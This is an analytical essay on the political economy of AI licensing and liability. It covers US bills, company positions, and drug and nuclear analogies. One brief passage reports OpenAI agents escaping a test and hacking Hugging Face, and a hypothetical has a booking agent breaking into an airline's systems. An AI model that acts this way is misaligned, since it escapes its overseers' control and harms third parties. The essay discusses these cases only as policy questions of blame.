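A refused licence could cost a frontier developer far more than a 3% tax. Yet the best-known call for AI licensing came from the head of a frontier developer. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than six months earlier and was ahead of its competitors, so critics accused him of trying to shut them out. Within weeks the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had applied Yandle's theory to AI, with executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. (Andreessen's firm invests in many start-ups, so he had an interest too.)

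### How OpenAI's position changed

A week after the hearing, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. That would have spared small firms until their models reached the threshold. OpenAI was less keen on approval in the European Union, which was already drafting its AI Act. It had lobbied the EU not to classify general-purpose models as "high-risk", which would have required checks before they went on sale. Washington had no licensing bill yet, so Altman's endorsement of licensing put no new requirements on OpenAI.

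In September 2023 Senator Blumenthal's office published a framework under which developers of models like GPT-4 would register with an independent body. That body could audit developers and make a licence conditional on testing before deployment. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Four months later Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

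In January 2025, between Altman's two appearances, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best, and an American licence could not have kept it out. Washington also turned against regulation in that period, with President Trump revoking President Biden's AI order on his first day in office. When Washington turned towards government approval of models in 2026, OpenAI went only part of the way back to its 2023 position, which suggests that politics was not the whole explanation.

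In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) analyses provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. Khan calls the evaluations and audits a "tollbooth" for any start-up that reaches the frontier. OpenAI therefore kept the parts of a licence that could burden newcomers, without the power to stop its own models. A more charitable reading, which Khan's analysis partly supports, is that nobody yet has tests good enough to justify a veto. Both readings suggest that OpenAI's remaining objection is to the veto.

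### Federal review before release

The federal government already reviews models before release, although Congress has never required it. CAISI's testing began as a voluntary arrangement. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American developer had signed up by the spring of 2026 and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards so it could look for dangerous abilities.

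In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might approve AI models the way it approves medicines, but the tech industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that the order set up a voluntary review in which a developer would give the government early access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the benchmarks for deciding which models are covered will be classified, so developers may never see them.

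Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a national security law site, argued that the administration had no choice, because the order invoked no statute that would authorise permits, and courts would have blocked them.

Ten days later the Commerce Department found another route. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The department was using its powers over exports, which also cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. (If it had been able to check each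 user's nationality, it might have kept serving Americans, so this power is narrower than a real licence.)

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman introduced the change of plan with the words "Bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only, given what had just happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion.

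The administration finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

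Two bills from the first days of December 2026 would write model approval into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organisations would test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes civil penalties and would make developers liable for some of what their models do.

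| Scheme | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal review | Government, with classified benchmarks | In practice, through export controls | Operating without a licensing statute |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, by a deadline | No | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators | Yes | Company proposal |
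| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, by withholding approval | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Draft text released 2 December |

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit the speed of AI development by requiring a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

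A limit on inputs is a quota, so whom it favors depends on the baseline. Suppose every developer may increase its computing by 50% a year. A leader that uses 40 units can go to 60, while a small rival with 5 can go to 7.5, so the gap between them widens from 35 to 52.5. A newcomer with no past use would get no allowance. The rule would favor the leaders, as permits based on past use do. Limits on capability growth have the same problem, and there is also no agreed way to measure that growth.

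In September, Dario Amodei said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The pause is stronger evidence of intent than a statement, though a pause by one company is easy to end.

### Anthropic's aviation proposal

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework and an essay by Amodei. The framework proposed a testing system modeled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The government would be able to block a deployment that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened. Two days later, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic still believed the government should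 be able to block unsafe deployments, but not in this way.

There is no agreed test for whether an AI model will evade its developer's control, or for how close it is to improving itself without human help. That makes aviation a hard example to follow, although it is an appealing one because flying is very safe and several manufacturers and many airlines still make money. Aircraft inspectors work with standards that engineers have refined for decades. They know roughly what load a wing must bear and can bend one until it breaks. Khan raises the lack of agreed tests as an objection to OpenAI's blueprint, and it applies with more force to Anthropic's framework, since a bad test does more damage when failing it keeps a product off the market. Somebody would also have to create a profession of independent evaluators, settle what counts as a failure, and give the government enough experts to check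 the evaluators' work.

The FAA also lacks enough experts, so it let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, including on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then tightened the rules on delegation. A regulator that depends on companies for its knowledge may end up licensing whatever the companies say is safe.

Sceptics doubt that Anthropic wants the government to have much of a veto over models. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that a spokesperson said represented the framework. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

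### Entry barrier or veto

Stigler's theory predicts that large developers will welcome licences as barriers to new competitors. The opposite prediction is that they will resist licences, because a licence gives officials a veto over the developers' most valuable product.

Suppose a new model will bring in $12 billion in the year before a better one replaces it. Testing and paperwork for a licence cost $50 million. If the review takes 30 days and customers buy from competitors in the meantime, the developer loses another $1 billion in sales. A 5% chance of refusal adds an expected loss of $600 million. The total is about $1.65 billion, compared with $360 million for a 3% tax on sales. To make up for that loss, the licence would have to exclude enough rivals to raise the developer's sales by almost 14%.

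If every competitor must wait the same 30 days, customers have nothing newer to switch to, and most of the $1 billion loss goes away. The licence then pays for itself if it raises sales by about 5%. Developers should therefore mind a uniform delay much less than one that officials can impose on a single company.

The record mostly supports the veto prediction. The industry pushed back against drug-style approval in May 2026, when it was a real possibility. TensorFeed reports that the White House withdrew the review order hours before a planned signing on 28 May, after calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's adviser David Sacks. TensorFeed is a minor outlet and its report needs better confirmation, but if it is right, two heads of frontier developers objected even to a voluntary review. Meta and xAI could easily have afforded to comply, so cost can't have been the problem.

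Anthropic is the main exception. It asked for the government to have a veto over models, and didn't withdraw the request when the government used that power against it. Anthropic may believe that some models are too dangerous to release. It may also expect its spending on safety tests to give it an advantage over rivals if models need approval. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, and Carpenter and Moss would not accept either as proof of capture.

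The entry-barrier theory is more useful for predicting which parts of a licence developers will accept. OpenAI proposed compulsory tests, annual audits and public reports, all of which cost a large company a small share of its revenue.

### What happened with drugs

Economists have studied drug approval more closely than almost any other licence. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve it. They already had to show that it was safe.

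Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after the law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. The number also fell in Britain over those years, so the law probably caused only part of the drop. The law did not close the industry to newcomers. Small biotechnology firms invent many new drugs, but often sell them to large companies that can pay for the final trials. Licensing therefore left room for new ideas while giving incumbents a large share of the profit.

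Delay became drug companies' main complaint about the FDA and their main route to influence over it. In the 1980s a typical review took more than two years. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, in return for target dates, and most reviews now take about a year or less. The fees pay for most of the drug-review programme, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. A drug still needs approval if the FDA misses its target date, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint a missed deadline would automatically allow a model onto the market.

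These negotiations seem likely to lead to capture, but signs of favouritism are easy to misread. Carpenter showed in a 2004 model that an uncaptured regulator may still treat established firms better, because it knows more about them and has less to fear from their products. If CAISI eventually approves OpenAI's models faster than a start-up's, that alone won't show that OpenAI has captured it.

Drug companies have good reasons to tolerate FDA review, and AI developers lack those reasons. A new drug usually gets at least five years of protection from generic copies, and its maker can recover some of the patent time lost to review. The developer of an approved model would have to compete immediately with every other approved model, and might have only months before a better one came out.

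### Written criteria and official discretion

Under a licence with written criteria, a developer can test its own model in advance to estimate its chances of approval, and can appeal if officials ignore the rules. Under the present system, it is difficult to predict a decision or appeal it. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* begins with the question of what makes a model covered, and export control decisions are largely exempt from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

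This kind of discretion rewards companies for being on good terms with the president. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could secretly hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's. It had in mind the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which had been going on since February. Transformer couldn't tell whether the June order was about safety or about punishing a company the administration disliked. Amazon apparently prompted the order by reporting a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon sells its own models, so one could suspect it of trying to raise a rival's costs, but it also owns a stake in Anthropic and would have lost money from the ban.

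Besides industry capture, licensing creates a risk of abuse by officials. If they can approve or reject a developer's models without giving reasons, they can also demand favours from the developer, which may find it easier to comply than to sue. Written criteria reduce both risks, although they go out of date and a developer can train a model to pass a known test. Tech Policy Press suggests a sensible compromise: keep the tests classified but publish the rule for which models must take them.

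### Which developers need a licence

Whether a law keeps newcomers out depends largely on how it defines a covered model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would apply to any developer whose systems cross a computing-power threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Small firms would be exempt at first because they cannot afford such large training runs. But if the cost of computing halves every two years, a run that costs $100 million in 2026 will cost $25 million in 2030, and a fixed threshold will cover many more companies.

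A threshold based on a company's revenue exempts firms while they are small, even a reckless firm with a dangerous model. A third option is to cover only models that match or exceed the best available, which is roughly how the Center for American Progress describes the models in the federal framework. This definition would burden the leading companies and help their followers, because a company that stayed a year behind would never need a licence, even as its models became more dangerous each year.

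In a bill introduced in 2024, U.S. senators wrote that new requirements should not bar new entrants. That is hard to guarantee, because any threshold low enough to cover every dangerous model will eventually cover some small companies' models too. The government could pay for small firms' tests, much as the FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application.

Wherever the threshold is set, open-weight developers can wait for approval before releasing a model, but they can't obey an order to reverse a release. Foreign developers may ignore the licence and post their models online. The government could stop American cloud companies from offering those models, but it couldn't stop everyone from downloading them.

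### How hard developers will fight, and what would last

A licence is easier on developers than a tax in one respect, because an approved model can earn any amount without further payment. It might also keep some newcomers out. But developers could recover the cost of delays from customers only if unlicensed foreign and open-weight models were not good enough to replace theirs. Because refusing a licence can stop a product altogether, we should expect the heaviest lobbying over the grounds for refusal, the time limits for reviews and what happens when those limits are missed. Third Way's *Check before launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which would leave it poorly equipped for those arguments.

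Developers' resistance to licensing may be weaker than it was before June 2026, because the alternative to a licence is now an unpublished process that can take a model offline in 90 minutes, rather than no approval at all. Timewell, a consultancy, reports that OpenAI does not want government-limited access to become the default and is working with the administration on a repeatable process. A developer in that position could come to prefer a statute with deadlines and appeals.

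Congress may still not pass a statute. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Asked that month about the prospects, Democratic senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate. They will also be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, and Trump might object to a statute that replaced his discretion with fixed criteria. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026),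 Maloy stresses that the act would give companies clear rules and leave room for states.

The present review rests on an executive order and on companies' cooperation, so a new president or even a change in mood could end it. The export powers behind it and the precedent it set will remain.

A statutory licence would probably last longer. Drug approval has survived since 1938, and the companies it restrains now help to defend it. When a federal judge suspended the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone in 2023, hundreds of drug-company executives signed a letter supporting the FDA's authority. They had built their businesses around its decisions, as Patashnik would predict. Under the MONITOR Act, verification organisations would depend on the licence for their income and would have a similar reason to defend it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be less independent of a hostile president,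 who could reassign them or leave their posts empty. Binding standards also have outside supporters. The advocacy group ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter asking Senate leaders for such standards (ARI, 2026). This coalition is broader than AI safety groups could form alone.

A licensing requirement can remain in law while approval becomes a formality, particularly if the agency is understaffed and has to meet deadlines. Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, the main rules would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. Developers could spend those 18 months lobbying over the standards, and the new administration could delay the standards before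 anyone had invested in meeting them.

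## Liability for harm caused by AI

Instead of approving AI models in advance, a government can let people harmed by them sue the developer. In September 2026 the Trump administration said it preferred this approach. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, also prefers product liability to an approval regime. Frontier developers have been far less enthusiastic about liability.

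### Negligence, strict liability, caps and safe harbours

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They also apply a version of it to defective products, though they often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was reasonable. A cap limits how much a developer can owe, and a safe harbour protects it from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions, such as publishing a safety report.

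Suppose criminals use a model to steal a hospital's records. To win a negligence case against the developer, the hospital must show what a reasonable developer would have done and that this would have stopped the theft. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants strict liability for catastrophic harm, calls this an "impossible burden" because the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The burden is not impossible, since courts can order companies to hand over documents, but the process is slow and expensive. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would still have to show that the model made a difference, which is difficult if the criminals might have managed without it.

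Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose a model would earn $80 million but cause an expected $100 million of damage to strangers, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million, so it does not release the model. This effect appeals to those who want to move the risk from society to the companies that expect the revenue, as *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) proposes.

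### When a developer cannot pay

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when lawsuits control risk better than rules set in advance. Lawsuits work better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does. They also cost less to administer, because courts act only after somebody claims to have been harmed. Rules work better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or might escape suit because nobody can trace the harm to it.

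Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which strongly favors liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and investigators might never learn which open-weight model was used to help design a virus, so there is also a strong case for regulation. Shavell thought society should often use both, and that seems right for AI.

The training run from the discussion of taxes shows why a developer's ability to pay matters. The run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and $30 million of safety work would halve that chance. A strictly liable developer that can pay in full will do the work, because it cuts the expected bill from $100 million to $50 million. But a developer worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so the work cuts its expected bill only from $20 million to $10 million, and it won't spend $30 million to save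 $10 million. A legal cap of $200 billion would have the same effect on a richer developer.

| Most the developer can pay | Saving from the work under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $500 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
| $200 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $16 billion | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |

A developer saves more by doing the work under negligence because it then owes nothing, which saves its whole expected bill instead of half. A developer worth $500 billion would therefore do the work under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell pointed out this advantage of negligence in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. But the advantage depends on courts getting the standard of care right, and there are few settled standards for training a frontier model.

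Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed making developers pay extra for near misses. If a $10 million accident showed that a model could easily have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. This would give developers a reason to take care while they could still pay damages. But juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and two juries' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares several approaches to liability for AI agents and calls for more work on combining them.

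### SB 1047

California came close to adopting a mixture of liability and regulation in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law. The bill was mainly meant to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

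Victims could already sue a developer for negligence. SB 1047 would have left that law in place and given them no new right to sue, but people on both sides of the debate often talked as if the bill would introduce liability for AI.

Anthropic's July 2024 letter was the most revealing because in it the company asked for more reliance on liability. Anthropic wanted legislators to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. It also wanted to stop the attorney general from suing over poor precautions before harm occurred, except in a few cases, such as when a catastrophe was imminent or the developer had no safety protocol or had lied about it. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

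Wiener accepted much of this. In August he removed the division and a penalty for perjury in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill gave oversight to a nine-member board instead. Wiener also changed the developers' duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care", and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain.

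These amendments moved the bill from regulation towards liability, which is the weaker tool for the largest disasters. The developer worth $200 billion in the table skips the safety work because nobody can make it pay enough after a disaster. But Anthropic had a serious argument for the change, which was that nobody knew enough in 2024 to prescribe the right precautions. That argument makes the amendments poor evidence of capture, though they are still good evidence that industry influenced the bill.

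The other letters objected to different things:

- Meta argued that the bill would make it too risky to publish open-weight models and relied on safety standards that did not exist.
- OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision.
- The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the shutdown requirement and to making the original developer answer for what others did with its model.
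- Andreessen Horowitz and other start-up investors feared that the cost would reach small companies, although the thresholds exempted nearly all of them at first.

Meta's opposition fits its business, since it can't recall a model it has published. The start-up investors also depended on open-weight models that their companies could adapt. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have come under the bill, called the decision tough but said California should probably pass the bill. Engadget also lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters.

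The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He didn't mention open-weight models or lawsuits.

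Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 support a law that covers more companies, which the bill's corporate opponents hadn't requested. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him anyway and said that the bill would have stifled innovation. This mismatch makes it reasonable to doubt that his veto message gives all his motives, but it doesn't show what the others were. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept many of the disclosure requirements but left out the duty of reasonable care.

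### Bills to limit liability

A 2026 Illinois bill would be much more favorable to developers. PPC Land reports that Senate Bill 3444, which the Democrat Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are those on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The developer would also need to have published safety and transparency reports, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

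OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it focused on the most serious risks and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. But under the bill, a developer that was merely negligent would owe nothing for a catastrophe, so the safety work in the example would save it no money. The developer would still be liable for smaller accidents, which is backwards if the aim is to prevent disasters. Publishing a report is also much easier than proving reasonable care.

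Anthropic supported SB 3261, an Illinois bill that is a rival to SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and make them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a similar exchange in Congress in June 2025. Her RISE Act would shield developers from many civil suits if they met disclosure requirements, while the doctors, lawyers and financial advisers who used their models would remain responsible for their own advice, according to NBC News Clone's summary of NBC's reporting. This makes some sense where a professional can check the model's work, but much less for a model that acts by itself.

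### Bills to expand liability

Most of the newer federal proposals would make developers easier to sue, and Republicans sponsor several of them.

| Proposal | When the developer would pay |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley, September 2025) | Negligent design or warnings, broken warranties, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn, draft of March 2026) | Failure to prevent foreseeable harm |
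| Hawley-Murphy bill (2026) | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan, draft of October 2026) | Harm by an AI agent, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, draft of December 2026) | A model's unintended actions against third parties |

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, which would settle an old argument about whether software is a product. Hawley compared AI to a faulty toy car, whose maker can be sued if it hurts a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, lists the bill's four kinds of claim. A company that uses another developer's model could ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent,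 according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That condition deals sensibly with Shavell's problem, because the victim can still sue the company if the developer has gone bankrupt.

The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) shows that the bill would also limit contract terms that restrict liability. A developer that fears lawsuits can use such terms to try to shift the cost to its customers. The Future of Life Institute says in its own model bill that developers routinely do this to businesses with little ability to test the underlying model.

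Lori Trahan's October House draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This is strict liability, which is tougher than the duty of care that senators were discussing in September. Under the senators' plan, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

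The SAFE AI Act also concentrates on third parties. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap flight and the agent breaks into an airline's computers to get one. The airline had no agreement with the developer, so unlike a customer, it had no chance to negotiate a lower price or a guarantee in return for the risk. If the user had ordered the break-in, the clause would presumably not apply, because the action was intended. Lawyers would dispute the cases in between, such as a user who tells an agent to get the fare "by any means".

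### What existing law already covers

*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible, and accused the AI labs of warning that they might destroy the world while wanting a "liability shield".

Existing law probably does not give Bessent what he wants. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that few precedents address how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between them and their users. On 30 September several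 senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Existing law looks stronger for harm to a chatbot's own users. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. Tech Policy Press also counted more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

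These are allegations, and a court may reject them, but they show that attorneys general think they can act without a new AI statute. Court rulings give them some support. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over her son's suicide, and the court let a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict or binding rule. Settlements compensate families but give other developers little guidance on what the law requires.

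The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They make manufacturers strictly liable for defects that injure people or damage their property, but exempt free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The rules are less strict than Trahan's draft because a claimant must still prove a defect.

### The nuclear bargain

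Congress has already tried a compromise between full liability and immunity for an industry that might cause a catastrophe. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from ruinous liability, and private insurers would cover no more than $60 million per accident. A government study published in 1957 estimated that a very bad accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required plants to buy the available insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

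The terms have become harder on the industry. From 1975, Congress replaced the government's money with a pool funded by the plants' owners. Each reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds that, every owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Liability is capped at the total, about $16 billion. The companies also give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. If the damage exceeds the cap, the law requires Congress only to consider what else to do.

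The cap acts as a subsidy because the plants don't pay to insure against damage above it. Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely because they depend on the chance of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For 100 reactors, these estimates range from $60 million to $2.2 billion a year. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $200 billion, more than ten times the American cap.

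A similar arrangement for AI could guarantee victims some compensation even if the developer responsible went bankrupt. Five developers could match the nuclear total by pledging $3.2 billion each. They would then have a reason to watch one another, as nuclear operators did after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident by setting up an institute to inspect each other's plants. But leading developers who ran such a pool could overcharge newcomers or keep them out, which is the entry barrier Stigler would expect incumbents to seek.

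Developers would also need insurers to cover the first layer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers retreating from AI risks and proposes government measures to build a market. Insurers have reason to be cautious, because a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

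The worst feature of a liability cap is that it weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm. In the training example, a $16 billion cap would leave the public bearing more than 98 per cent of the expected damage, and the $30 million of safety work would save the developer less than $1 million. Nuclear power has a strict licensing system to make up for this. SB 3444 would have given AI developers more protection than a cap does, without a licensing system or compulsory insurance.

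### Why developers accept disclosure and fight lawsuits

The expected cost of liability may be fairly low. If a developer worth $200 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a judgment equal to its full value, its expected annual loss is $200 million. A 3 per cent tax on $50 billion of revenue would cost it $1.5 billion. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies should therefore prefer liability to the tax.

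The people who run developers are in a different position, because much of their wealth and their life's work is in one company. They also can't be sure that the chance is one in 1,000 rather than one in 50, and few insurers want to take the risk. Lawsuits let outsiders read internal messages, and a mandatory safety report adds to the developer's legal risk because it may become evidence that the company knew about a danger. A developer that expects to have to publish such reports therefore has reason to ask for protection from lawsuits in return, which is the exchange in SB 3444 and the RISE Act.

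Unlike most safety rules, uncapped liability does little to keep out new competitors. A start-up with $40 million can lose only $40 million, while Google could lose trillions. Large developers therefore get little of the protection from competition that usually makes safety rules easier for them to accept, unless the law also requires insurance that small companies can't afford.

Developers' support for liability has so far been narrow. Anthropic endorsed liability in 2024, but as an alternative to enforcement before harm occurs, and under a negligence standard that would give weight to its own safety protocol. Its support for SB 3261 in Illinois was less of a concession than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't allow children to use its chatbot, so liability for harm to children would mostly fall on OpenAI and other rivals. Anthropic may also think the rule is right. Musk's endorsement of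 SB 1047 was a real concession, though the bill added little to what victims could already claim. None of these endorsements was for strict, uncapped liability.

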